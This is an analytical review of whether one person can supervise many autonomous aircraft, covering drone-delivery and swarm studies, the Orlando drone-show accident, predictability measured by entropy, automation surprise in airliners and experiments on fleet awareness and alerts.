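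The evidence is weaker than "debunk" implies, even for delivery drones. The study tested only six pilots, with three on each side of the comparison between 10 and 24 nests. Adams and colleagues cite a calculation made in advance that, under certain assumptions, a study with six pilots had an 89% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With so few people, that presumably depends on taking many readings from each. Extra readings make the result more certain for those six, but they can't show how much other pilots would differ. All six were trained Wing pilots, which makes the test more realistic than one with students. Wing also provided the simulator, the building and the staff who triggered the events, and it has a commercial interest in the result.

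The order of the shifts is a bigger problem, because every pilot had the larger number of drones second, after an hour of practice with the smaller number. Many said the beginning of the first shift felt harder because they didn't know what to expect. For the group with 24 nests, the workload score in routine blocks fell from 34 to 25 between the start and end of that first shift. The formula predicts a 17% rise, or about 5 points on a score of 29, which practice could easily have hidden.

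One comparison in the data is harder to explain by practice. Because of an error the researchers never traced, pilots tested in the first week had about 90 drones in the air during their second shift, while pilots tested in the second week had about 62. Both groups had already had one shift of practice, and their workload scores were not substantially different. However, the groups were very small and made up of different people.

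#### What the questions tested

The awareness scores are less impressive given the questions behind them. The pilots answered the same three in every block. At two minutes, they said which crewed aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display they considered most erratic. At four and a half minutes, they said whether they expected to change the system status in the next three minutes. At eight minutes, they said whether they expected the system's operability to change in the next two minutes.

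None of these questions was about what a particular delivery drone was doing or would do next. A pilot could have lost track of all 76 drones and still answered every question correctly. Adams and colleagues point out that the pilots had few decisions to make, and that these depended on traffic and weather. This is a reasonable defence of the questions as a test of the job, but the study still can't show whether someone supervising 76 aircraft has a usable picture of each one.

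Many of the questions were also easy. When no encounter was under way, naming any crewed aircraft on the display counted as correct. The right answer to the other two questions was "no", although in the last block this was true only if the pilot had already paused deliveries. Someone who named an aircraft at random and answered "no" to the other two would have got at least 14 of the 18 questions in a shift right, or 78%. The pilots gave 8 wrong answers out of 108 in the first shift and 4 out of 108 in the second, a difference of only four answers.

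#### The missed weather change

Seven of the eight wrong answers in the first shift came from the block where the weather changed. Four of the six pilots had not paused deliveries by the first question about the system's status, more than two minutes after the new weather report. Three still had not by the next question, more than five minutes after the report.

This matters more than the percentages because it was the only event in the shift that required the pilot to act. Watching the weather is also one of the few jobs that dependable drones leave to the supervisor. The pilots weren't overloaded at the time, so a low workload score didn't mean they knew what was going on.

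The researchers plausibly attribute some of this to how the test was run. Wing's normal weather tools show live conditions that an experimenter can't alter, so the pilots got a few lines of coded text in the corner of a screen instead. In the first shift, the important change was from 16012KT to 17022KT, which meant that the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22. A pilot could easily miss that, and a proper alert would probably have helped. After the first two pilots, the briefings also began to include when to expect the new report. According to the m:N Working Group's summary of a July 2025 talk by Adams, awareness was lowest at first in the weather task and improved with better briefings.

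Most pilots handled the weather better in the second shift, which Adams and colleagues attribute to learning. The pilots had already seen the weather change at the same point in the first shift, although that change brought wind and the second brought low cloud. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence of whether having more drones helped or hurt.

The researchers planned two phases from the start. In the first, they varied the numbers of drones and nests because they expected these to have little effect and wanted a baseline. In the second, they plan to vary things they expect to make the job harder, such as the size of the area, how densely the drones fill it and how varied its geography is. Adams's July 2025 talk covered the first phase. Its summary states the conclusion more cautiously than the original report did, saying that the numbers of nests and drones "may not impact" performance.

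### Commanding a swarm

Wing's pilots supervised simulated drones, but the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran trials with real vehicles. In its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme, DARPA sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on US Army training sites. A person had to direct the vehicles as they searched buildings for printed tags representing intelligence, bombs, enemies and civilians.

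Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their team took part in the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two trained commanders worked in shifts, one at a time. They could not see the town or the robots directly, and each wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's fleet had 183 vehicles in total, including 139 drones, although the team had planned for at least 250. A second team's paper, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), describes a system built for one operator to command more than 150 vehicles.

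The commander controlled the swarm by choosing tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software picked suitable vehicles nearby, and the vehicles planned their own routes. A drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one without being told to. Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. She told Oregon State University that "a single human can't" drive each vehicle when there are that many.

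The team used an earlier version of the Wing study's method to estimate workload from sensors, except for the visual part, which came from a model. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% were in the overload range. The team also reported that the commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold. Both can be true if the overloads were short, and Adams told Mobility Engineering that they lasted "just for a few minutes at a time". The commanders still completed their missions, often in difficult conditions.

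So one person can direct a very large group of robots through a real task, at least after training and with the right software. The study gives less evidence about how well that person knows what each robot is doing. Its main figures measure workload, and a commander who isn't overloaded can still be wrong about where a drone is. Vehicles also lost contact from time to time because the radio network needed a line of sight to its base station, so the commander could not have had a current picture of all of them.

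A swarm can tolerate that because its vehicles cost between about $750 and $3,900 each, and another one could often do a missing robot's job. An air taxi's passengers can't be replaced like that, and a few minutes of overload is longer than the two minutes the taxi supervisor spent on the hot motor. Whether 3.2% is low enough depends on what can go wrong during those minutes.

Adams also argued in her talk to the m:N Working Group that communication demands, rather than the number of vehicles, drove the commanders' workload and performance in the swarm work. If she is right, a limit on the number of aircraft could miss the real problem, because a supervisor with four aircraft and constant radio calls might be worse off than one with forty aircraft and no calls.

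### The drone-show example

Adams and colleagues call drone light shows a "compelling example" of how autonomy can offset the effect of numbers. One pilot can be in charge of hundreds of drones as they form pictures in the sky. Less than four months after their report came out, a show in Orlando went badly wrong.

On 21 December 2024, the drone-show company Sky Elements flew a holiday show with 500 drones over Lake Eola. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five drones did not accept their launch data, and the crew got all 500 onto the network only about five minutes before the show. They restarted the fleet and removed two drones that still showed faults. The layers of drones rose unevenly at lift-off. As the drones moved into their first picture, some collided and fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face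 and chest. FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that he needed open-heart surgery.

The NTSB published its final report in September 2026, and WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) gives the main findings. Someone had set the show's centre about 5 metres from its correct position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths. The show was also rotated by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought it about 18 metres closer to the audience. The safety margin was reduced further because the pilot had not updated the laptop after the company changed its standard setting for the virtual boundary around the show. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre correctly over the launch site.

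The mistakes happened before take-off, and not because the pilot had too many drones to watch. The drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute, so watching it more closely would probably not have helped. We also can't tell from one accident how often shows go wrong, and this pilot had worked on about 300 of them.

The argument from rare faults has a gap. The arithmetic for 76 dependable drones is based on faults coming one at a time, but in Orlando a shared error spread through the fleet, and the pilot lost control of 43 drones. At two minutes each, as in the earlier illustration, a supervisor would need almost an hour and a half to deal with 43 faults. Nobody could have dealt with them individually, so the outcome depended on whether there was a safe command for the whole fleet.

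The drone show's pilot told investigators that stepping in could have created more hazards. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, he considered the steps needed to pause the show, the recovery of the drones in the air and their planned paths, and decided that it was safest to let the show go on. The remaining drones finished it and landed. Wing's pause is easier to use because it only stops new departures and lets drones already in the air complete their deliveries, but it would be less useful if the drones in the air were the problem.

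Light-show drones are also a poor example of autonomy because they follow paths programmed in advance, whereas the taxi that turned to avoid a storm chose its own path. Someone who knows the program can predict the whole show, but the show can still go wrong if the program contains a mistake.

Sky Elements accepted the findings and said its crew had not followed its procedures that night. The drones still fly themselves, but the company has put more people in charge of them. FOX 35 reports that it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, locked flight settings, larger safety zones and an independent check of the show's parameters.

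## Two views of whether autonomous behaviour is harder to predict

An air taxi that turns left to avoid a storm chooses its own path, and many people conclude that such aircraft must be harder to predict than ones that follow a script. Others think that well-tested software is easier to predict than a human pilot, because it reacts to the same storm in the same way every time. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "predictable", which people use in at least three senses.

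### What people mean by "predictable"

Software is deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same output. The taxi's route planner may well be deterministic, in which case it would turn left every time it was given the same weather map, battery charge and nearby traffic. Determinism doesn't help a supervisor predict that turn if they can't see the weather map.

Developers often care more about whether they can bound the behaviour, or show that it stays within certain limits. They might show that the taxi never comes within 500 metres of another aircraft, whichever route it takes, without being able to predict the route.

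The supervisor needs to predict the aircraft's behaviour early enough to act on the prediction. If it takes ten seconds to warn an air taxi that is about to land, predicting an aircraft's left turn two seconds ahead doesn't help.

An aircraft can be predictable in some of these ways but not others. A drone that searches a field in a random pattern isn't deterministic, but its developers can keep it inside the field with a software fence, and its supervisor can correctly predict that it will still be there in five minutes, which is enough for many purposes. The taxi's left turn could be deterministic and well within every safety limit and still surprise the supervisor.

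Reliability also differs from predictability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that a failure can be predictable. If low sun always blinds a drone's camera, the drone is unreliable at dusk, but a supervisor who knows about the fault can plan around it. In a military example from Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, if testing shows that a camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look out for that error. They have no reason to suspect an error that never came up in testing.

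Diplomats have run into the same ambiguity in negotiations on autonomous weapons. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a conceptual study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asked what it means to call military AI predictable and how predictable it must be for a given use. UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), said that the meaning of "predictability" was still significantly ambiguous. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary by Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), says that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, and that it depends on the environment and on how well the user can understand the system. The 2020 study nevertheless recommended developing standard metrics to grade it.

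### Measuring predictability in bits

One possible metric is entropy, which information theory uses to measure uncertainty. To calculate it, the supervisor or a researcher lists the things an aircraft might do next and gives each a probability. The entropy, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. If all n options are equally likely, this simplifies to log₂ n.

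A parcel drone with one scripted route has an entropy of 0 bits because that route has a probability of 1. If the taxi could pass the storm by any of four routes and the supervisor considers them equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so the supervisor would have to ask two yes-or-no questions to find out the route. For the same taxi, a supervisor who had watched it in many storms might give one route an 85% chance and the other three 5% each, which lowers the entropy to about 0.85 bits. An engineer with the planner's weather feed might already know the route, in which case the entropy is 0 bits.

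Showing the chosen route on the display returns the supervisor's uncertainty to 0 bits if the taxi always keeps to that route. If taxis abandoned a displayed route 10% of the time, and were equally likely to switch to any of the other three, about 0.63 bits would remain. The display also has to be updated often. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues warn in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) that people need time to understand what they see, and that a static snapshot becomes stale within seconds.

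Entropy measures how uncertain people are, but not whether they are right. A supervisor who is sure that the taxi will fly straight on has an entropy of 0 bits even if it does not. A related measure, surprisal, accounts for what the aircraft did. It equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the supervisor gave to that action. An action scores 2 bits if the supervisor gave it a one-in-four chance, and 5.6 bits if the chance was one in fifty. Averaged over many forecasts, surprisal is lowest for people who are both confident and correct. Neither measure accounts for how much a surprise matters, so a harmless sidestep can score the same as a turn towards another aircraft.

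### The case that autonomy is harder to predict

#### Data the supervisor lacks

An autonomous aircraft may change its plan because of something that only its sensors have detected. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a drowning person. When the confidence level of a drone's image-recognition software is high enough to indicate that it has found someone, the drone switches from searching to tracking the person and informs the other drones. The supervisor has no warning of this switch unless the display shows the confidence level rising.

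The same event can also lead to different actions. A DroneResponse drone with a low battery normally raises an alert and flies back to its launch point. An exception came out of discussions with the US Navy about sailors who fall overboard. If a drone had found someone and no other drone or rescue unit was nearby, the software would cancel the return, and the drone would eventually come down in the water and serve as a beacon. A supervisor who knew only the usual rule would expect the drone to return and might mistake the landing for a crash.

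People can also change the rules during a mission. One drone may have permission to start tracking immediately, while another needs human confirmation first. To predict what either drone will do when it detects a possible victim, the supervisor has to remember which rule applies to it.

#### Aircraft that react to each other

Cleland-Huang and colleagues explain that each drone in DroneResponse moves from one task to the next in response to its own sensor data and to messages from the control station or other drones. The software can also choose a new leader for a group of drones without anyone's approval. So to predict one drone's behaviour, the supervisor may first have to predict another's.

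In the taxi example, the left turn might make the landing taxi wait, which might make a third taxi due at the same pad divert. Each reaction is sensible, but a supervisor who missed the turn won't understand the diversion. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions in a swarm can create feedback loops, which may be more likely when the systems rely on machine learning. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes two researchers, Rahwan and Cebrian, who say that even the programmers cannot precisely predict behaviour that emerges this way.

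#### Learned control policies

A learned control policy uses a neural network to turn sensor readings into commands. Developers train the network on examples or simulated practice instead of writing out the rules. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes in such a network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, and that nobody can test every condition. The taxi could go left around one storm and right around another that looks the same to the supervisor. In that case, the developers may be no more able to bound the taxi's behaviour than the supervisor is to foresee it.

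The danger grows with the authority people give the network. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers opaque software that identifies objects. If a weapon can attack whatever that software identifies as a threat, it could make mistaken attacks that nobody could have foreseen.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says that autonomous weapons could develop strategies that weren't part of their programming. This concern applies mainly to systems that keep learning after delivery. A network that stops training before it is installed will usually give the same output for the same input, but that doesn't help a person predict the output.

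#### Software updates

A software update changes an aircraft that the supervisor has already learned to predict. Agrawal and colleagues suggest, for example, using people's corrections to retrain the software that recognises victims. The retrained drone should make fewer mistakes, but it might also start tracking things it used to ignore. Just after an update, a supervisor who has watched the old software respond to fifty storms could be worse at predicting the aircraft than a newcomer with no expectations. This is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have measured how well supervisors predict an aircraft's behaviour before and after an update.

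#### Lost links

An aircraft that can plan for itself can also carry on when it loses radio contact. *GURU* (2026) cites DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some of the programme's trials were run without communications or GPS. This ability is valuable in war, but until contact returns, the supervisor has only the aircraft's last report.

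If an aircraft out of contact chooses between two equally likely options every minute, after five minutes it could have made any of 32 sequences of choices, and the supervisor's uncertainty has grown to 5 bits. If the aircraft always flew home by a known route when it lost contact, the uncertainty about its route would stay at 0. Losing the link therefore adds the most uncertainty when the aircraft is also free to choose what to do.

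When UNIDIR released a later report by Holland Michel, he made a much broader claim about failures, saying that autonomous systems have failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" is too strong for failures that have already shown up in testing. The summary by Spazian and colleagues more carefully suggests that, because all autonomous systems fail, people can anticipate harm in general even if they can't say when or how it will happen. A supervisor could use that knowledge to keep the taxis further apart, but not to predict the next left turn.

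### The case that tested autonomy is easier to predict

Human pilots can be hard to predict too. Of four pilots facing the same storm, one might go left, another right, a third might slow down and the fourth might turn back. Any of them might choose differently when tired. Four autonomous air taxis with the same software and the same inputs should all do the same thing, so a supervisor who has learned how one behaves has learned how they all behave. Developers can also put the software through thousands of simulated storms and tell supervisors what it did, which an airline can't do with a newly hired pilot.

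People on this side can accept that some software is hard to predict even when it works as designed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decision-making, calls this the "predictability problem" and says thorough evaluation can reduce it.

The closest experimental support comes from a study of social media algorithms. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 25 algorithms for ranking posts. Participants saw a ranked feed but were not told the ranking rule. After some practice with feedback, they looked at pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

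Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

- Available: the idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind.
- Compact: people can treat it as a single idea.
- Aligned: the algorithm applies the idea in the same way as the person would.

Participants averaged 85% correct with algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% with the rest. They got 79.6% right even on the hardest algorithm that met all three, compared with 61.6% on the easiest of the others. The complexity of the software did not explain the difference. Participants could predict a ranking by writing quality, as judged by a large language model, but did much worse with a simple count of first-person pronouns because few of them thought to look for it.

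These results support the view that an aircraft with a very complicated planner can still be easy to predict, since any supervisor can understand "keep clear of storms". They also support the opposing view, because Popowski and colleagues count a rule as unavailable if it depends on hidden inputs, and the storm was hidden from the supervisor who was reading motor temperatures.

About 8% of participants got at least 80% of their predictions right even though their mental model barely matched the real rule or didn't match it at all. Their models worked because different features of a post, such as likes and views, tend to rise together. Similarly, a supervisor of air taxis could believe that the taxis avoid rain when they actually avoid turbulence. The supervisor's forecasts would be right when rain and turbulence occurred together, but wrong on a calm, rainy day.

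The experiment was large, and the researchers preregistered their prediction. However, several of the algorithms that people failed to predict were contrived, including one that ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their statistics. The 54% figure is therefore weak evidence about ordinary software. Participants also had only one algorithm to think about and no motor faults to deal with.

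A fleet can be predictable as a whole even if its individual aircraft are not. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes software that turns one written sentence into a search by several drones. In tests with one to five drones, mission time followed a simple law that an operator could use to decide how many to send. The tests had no human participants, so we don't know whether operators would make better decisions using this law.

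No one appears to have directly tested the central claim, that supervisors can predict the behaviour of tested autonomous software better than that of different human pilots. Software is probably more consistent than a group of pilots when the inputs are the same, but no two storms are identical. A supervisor can also ask a human pilot over the radio what they are about to do. The pilot shares much of the supervisor's training and common sense, which may make up for some of the variation between pilots.

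### From one aircraft to a fleet

A large fleet will often surprise even a supervisor who is good at predicting each aircraft. For example, if the supervisor has a 0.98 probability of foreseeing each aircraft's next change of plan, and surprises are independent across aircraft, the probability of no surprise from n aircraft is 0.98ⁿ.

| Aircraft | Chance of no surprise | Average number of surprises |
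|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 76 | 22% | 1.5 |

A supervisor of 76 aircraft would have to predict each one's next change about 99.9% of the time to have a 92% chance of not being surprised by any of them.

The aircraft in a real fleet don't behave independently, because they usually run the same software and often fly in the same weather. If one taxi's response to a storm surprises the supervisor, the others may do the same thing at the same moment. In the most extreme case, either all the aircraft surprise the supervisor or none do. The chance of no surprise is then 98% for a fleet of any size. A supervisor with 76 aircraft still gets an average of 1.5 surprises, but in 2% of cases gets all 76 at once.

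A more realistic fleet would be somewhere in between. If half of each aircraft's 2% risk came from a cause that affected the whole fleet, the chance of no surprise with 76 aircraft would be about 46%, and there would be a 1% chance that every aircraft surprised the supervisor at once. That 1% may matter more than the rest of the risk because the supervisor, like the pilot of the Orlando drone show, would have too many aircraft to deal with one at a time.

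Shared software can also help the supervisor. Once one taxi has turned left at a storm, the supervisor can expect the next three to turn left when they reach it. With four human pilots, the first pilot's turn would be a weaker guide to what the others would do. But shared software helps in this way only if the taxis reach the storm one after another and the supervisor notices the first turn.

### Automation surprises in airliners

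Airliner automation has surprised pilots for decades, even though it has mostly followed fixed rules and they sit in front of its displays, which might seem to make it easy to predict. Human-factors researchers call it an automation surprise when automation does something the pilots didn't expect, whether or not the automation was right.

In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods collected reports of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, a highly automated airliner for its time, and asked them how they monitored the automation. In a separate study, pilots also experienced surprises while flying full missions in an A320 simulator. The main problem was poor mode awareness, meaning that pilots did not know what the automation was doing or what it would do next. For example, a pilot may expect the aircraft to level off when the automation is in a mode that will keep it descending.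 Sarter and Woods saw such cases as failures of coordination between people and machines, not simply as pilot error.

Researchers still disagree about what causes automation surprise. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) used a field survey to compare an explanation based on the individual pilot's thinking with one based on how people make sense of a situation. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* recommends teaching pilots how the automation interacts with its environment, and says they don't need to know its engineering details. This fits the social media results, in which people could predict a language model's rankings without knowing how it worked inside.

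*Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that pilots had about three surprises a year on average in ordinary flying. Fewer than 10% of the cases that the researchers reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, where the aircraft was somewhere or doing something it shouldn't.

A rate of surprises that is tolerable with one aircraft may not be tolerable with many. If a pilot flies 600 hours a year (an assumption, not a survey figure), three surprises a year is one every 200 hours. A supervisor with four aircraft always in the air would then be surprised every 50 hours. With 76 always in the air, the supervisor would be surprised about every two and a half hours and would face an undesired state at most about once every 26 hours.

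The true rate of surprises for a supervisor could be higher or lower than the survey's. An autonomous taxi can choose between more actions than an airliner's autopilot, and its supervisor sees it only on a screen. A delivery drone on a short, routine flight has fewer chances to do something unexpected. The survey counted only the surprises that pilots noticed and remembered, and a supervisor with 76 aircraft could miss most surprises.

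### Experiments in forecasting

In other recent experiments, people have predicted the behaviour of chatbots and of characters in simple computer worlds. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people saw three examples of a scripted character moving around a grid, then the first 19 moves of a new run, and predicted the next five. This resembles supervision more closely than ranking posts does, because a supervisor often needs to look several steps ahead. Errors build up quickly in such forecasts. Someone with an 85% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others, would get all five right only 44% of the time.

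Watching an agent isn't always enough to learn how it behaves. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people saw part of an agent's run without knowing what pattern it followed, then predicted its next action. Their predictions were significantly more accurate after they had read a good explanation.

Forecasts can also be biased. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people predicted a chatbot's traits from the instructions they had given it, and the researchers compared these predictions with measurements of activity inside the model. The predictions and measurements were positively correlated for all fifteen traits that could be analysed, but people tended to overestimate desirable traits and underestimate undesirable ones, such as sycophancy. Supervisors with a similar bias would overestimate how well their aircraft behave, though a bias about chatbots may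 not carry over to aircraft.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read a small language model's reasoning on a problem and predicted how consistent its answers would be if it ran again. Their forecasts had rank correlations of 0.22 and 0.27 with the real results (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship), while a forecaster trained on the small model's behaviour reached 0.74. The behaviour was therefore fairly predictable, but only to a forecaster trained on that particular system. If people learn in a similar way, supervisors will need training on the aircraft they are going to supervise, not just general experience with automation. The small model also sometimes gave different answers to the same problem, so the argument that tested autonomy always does the same thing may not hold for aircraft that use language models to plan.

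Hardly any of this work involves people who supervise several aircraft. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) uses simulated drones, but it tests whether people notice a change that has already happened, rather than whether they can predict one. Participants watched seven-second clips of a flock from which one drone vanished, and then had to name the missing drone's colour. The Wing study didn't test forecasts about particular drones either.

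NASA's air-taxi experiment, apparently still unpublished, comes closest to testing whether autonomous behaviour is harder to predict, because participants must say which sector each aircraft will enter next. But they can answer many of these questions from an aircraft's speed and heading alone, without knowing when its software might turn it.

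## Whether the supervisor must follow each aircraft or only the fleet

To predict what an aircraft will do next, a supervisor must keep track of it. One person could conceivably do this with four air taxis, but hardly with 76 delivery drones. People disagree about whether this matters.

One side holds that a person responsible for every aircraft has to know what each one is doing and is about to do. At a panel discussion in July 2025, regulators from the United States, Canada, New Zealand, Brazil and the European air-traffic body Eurocontrol said that someone who must take over when required also has to monitor, have good situational awareness and be ready to act, according to the m:N Working Group's summary. The supervisor can't know in advance which of the four taxis will need help, so has to keep up with all of them. On this view, alerts don't remove that need, because they sound only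 once trouble has begun, and only for the kinds of trouble their designers thought of. A supervisor who doesn't already know that a taxi is low on battery also has to find that out before acting on its alert.

The other side holds that a supervisor needs only awareness of the fleet, plus alerts, until something goes wrong. Software can keep track of every aircraft's altitude at once, so it can follow individual aircraft better than people can. Someone who tries to follow 76 drones will probably follow none of them well, and may also overlook the weather. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* explains that researchers who study human control of swarms often aim for "scale invariance", in which the display hides individual robots' details so that one person can manage a swarm of any size. The paper adds that not all operators prefer such displays, and that operators often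 still need to look at a single robot to diagnose a fault.

Being accountable for every aircraft doesn't by itself mean the supervisor must follow each one. Andy Lacher of NASA told the July 2025 meeting that authority is the power to make decisions, responsibility is the duty to carry out a task, and accountability is the obligation to answer for an action. Software can take on some authority and responsibility, but only people and organisations can be accountable. A ship's captain is accountable for the ship even while asleep, because a competent officer is on watch. The case for following every aircraft therefore depends on whether the software is as competent as that officer and alerts the supervisor in time. If it doesn't, the supervisor is in what people at the panel called a "moral crumple zone", and takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

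### What the supervisor has to know, and when

How much the supervisor needs to know about one aircraft depends on what is happening.

| Situation | Questions about the fleet | Questions about one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Routine flight | Is the weather still good enough? Are the landing pads free? Is anything off its plan? | Where is it, and what will it do next? |
| Traffic conflict | Is another conflict developing elsewhere? | Which way is clear? Will it turn by itself, and when? |
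| Single failure | Can the others manage alone for a few minutes? | What has failed, how long can it stay up, and where can it land? |
| Handover to a colleague | Who has time to take it? | What is it doing, what orders has it already received, and what will it do next? |

The two sides disagree mainly about routine flight. A supervisor dealing with a hot motor needs details about that taxi, but the sides dispute whether the supervisor can collect them after the alert or must already have them. That depends on how much time there is. A supervisor can read the taxi's status page if it has ten minutes of battery left and a landing pad two minutes away, but may not have time to if the taxi will come too close to a helicopter in 25 seconds.

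### Experiments with growing fleets

The swarm experiment, in which viewers named the colour of a vanished drone, tested a very simple kind of fleet monitoring. Sixteen of the 34 people recruited online saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, which stayed the same size or changed by two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24, which changed by up to 16.

Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to viewers' accuracy. When the flock grew by eight, viewers were less accurate than when the previous clip had already shown a flock of the new size, and when it shrank by eight they were more accurate. After a small decrease, they tended to rate their workload as high as or higher than if the flock size had not changed, apparently because they still felt the effort of watching the larger flock. This effect disappeared with bigger changes.

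Viewers could answer correctly by noticing that there was one fewer red drone, without following any particular drone. A random guess would be right about a quarter of the time. According to the paper, software could also often flag a real failure. The finding about sudden changes is the most relevant to supervisors, because it suggests that someone who takes on eight of a colleague's drones at once may monitor them less well than someone who had them all along. However, seven-second clips are weak evidence of how well people monitor drones over a working shift.

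Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the real job in *FleetScape*. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated drones inspecting five city buildings. Each pilot did one seven-minute session with each fleet size: 5, 10 and 15 drones. They wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the site, a flat map and a status board. The drones flew their own inspection routes, while the pilots launched them, changed their routes and took manual control when necessary, for example after a drone lost its GPS position. Practice may have favoured one fleet size in the Wing study, but it should not have done so here because the researchers rotated the order of the sessions.

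Each session included three freeze-probe tests: one in normal flight, one during a GPS fault, and one during a GPS fault while drones were returning to land. Each test had three questions about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next, and three about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the mission (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
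| Awareness of the drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of the drones fell much further than awareness of the mission, and nearly all of that drop came as the number of drones rose from 5 to 10. Xu and colleagues suggest that the pilots reached the limit of their capacity to monitor the drones' status in that range. They also say that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness. This seems optimistic, since the score at 10 drones was almost as low as at 15.

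The pilots changed their methods as the fleet grew. With 5 drones, they intervened manually more often, and one said he rerouted drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the autonomy and reacted to problems. One mentally checked how well the drones were spread out, which surfaces were nearly finished, the audio warnings and the batteries. In effect, they monitored the fleet as a whole and responded to alerts because they couldn't keep up any other way.

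It worked fairly well for getting the inspection done. Multiplying the averages by the number of drones gives about 200 of the 532 inspection points covered with 5 drones and 480 with 15. The lower average per drone with 15 is less of a concern because 15 drones can't average more than about 35 if each point counts only once.

The averages make the comparison between the two kinds of awareness look clearer than it is. For one mission question, pilots had to say which buildings had drones working on them. With 15 drones and five buildings, the answer was probably "most of them", so the question may have become easier as the fleet grew. Scores on it rose from 0.65 to 0.80, while scores on how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The questions about drones probably became harder, because larger fleets had more GPS faults. Pilots never had to predict what a randomly chosen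 drone would do next. The study had only six pilots, and Xu and colleagues call their findings primarily exploratory.

Their design work also showed that focusing closely on one drone can make pilots less aware of the fleet. An early version of the display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it. Pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom.

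### Traffic conflicts and the limits of alerts

The most informative evidence on alerts comes from a NASA simulation of detect and avoid, which means noticing other air traffic and keeping clear of it. In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues analysed data from 15 active-duty drone pilots who each controlled one, three and five simulated Reapers, which are large military drones. In each 40-minute session, the pilots sent the drones to circle over target areas for four or five minutes at a time, and twice they searched a video feed for something such as a traffic accident. They chose each drone's targets and set its circling pattern themselves, so they had far more to do per aircraft than Wing's pilots.

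Each session had six scripted conflicts with other aircraft. The software sounded a caution 55 seconds before a drone was due to come too close to other traffic, or a warning if only 25 seconds remained. "Too close" meant roughly within two thirds of a nautical mile horizontally and 450 feet vertically. Pilots could see the full traffic picture for only one drone at a time and had to click to switch to another.

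| | 1 drone | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts in which a drone came too close | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Average time before sending a drone back to its route | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Average time a drone circled beyond its assigned time | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Average time to answer a question about aircraft status | 44 s | 69 s | 81 s |

With the alerts, pilots kept the drones far enough from traffic in 262 of 265 conflicts. One of the three failures came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic but returned to the route too soon. When there was only one conflict, pilots took about 12 seconds to send the first command if they were already viewing the affected drone, and 14 to 16 seconds if they weren't.

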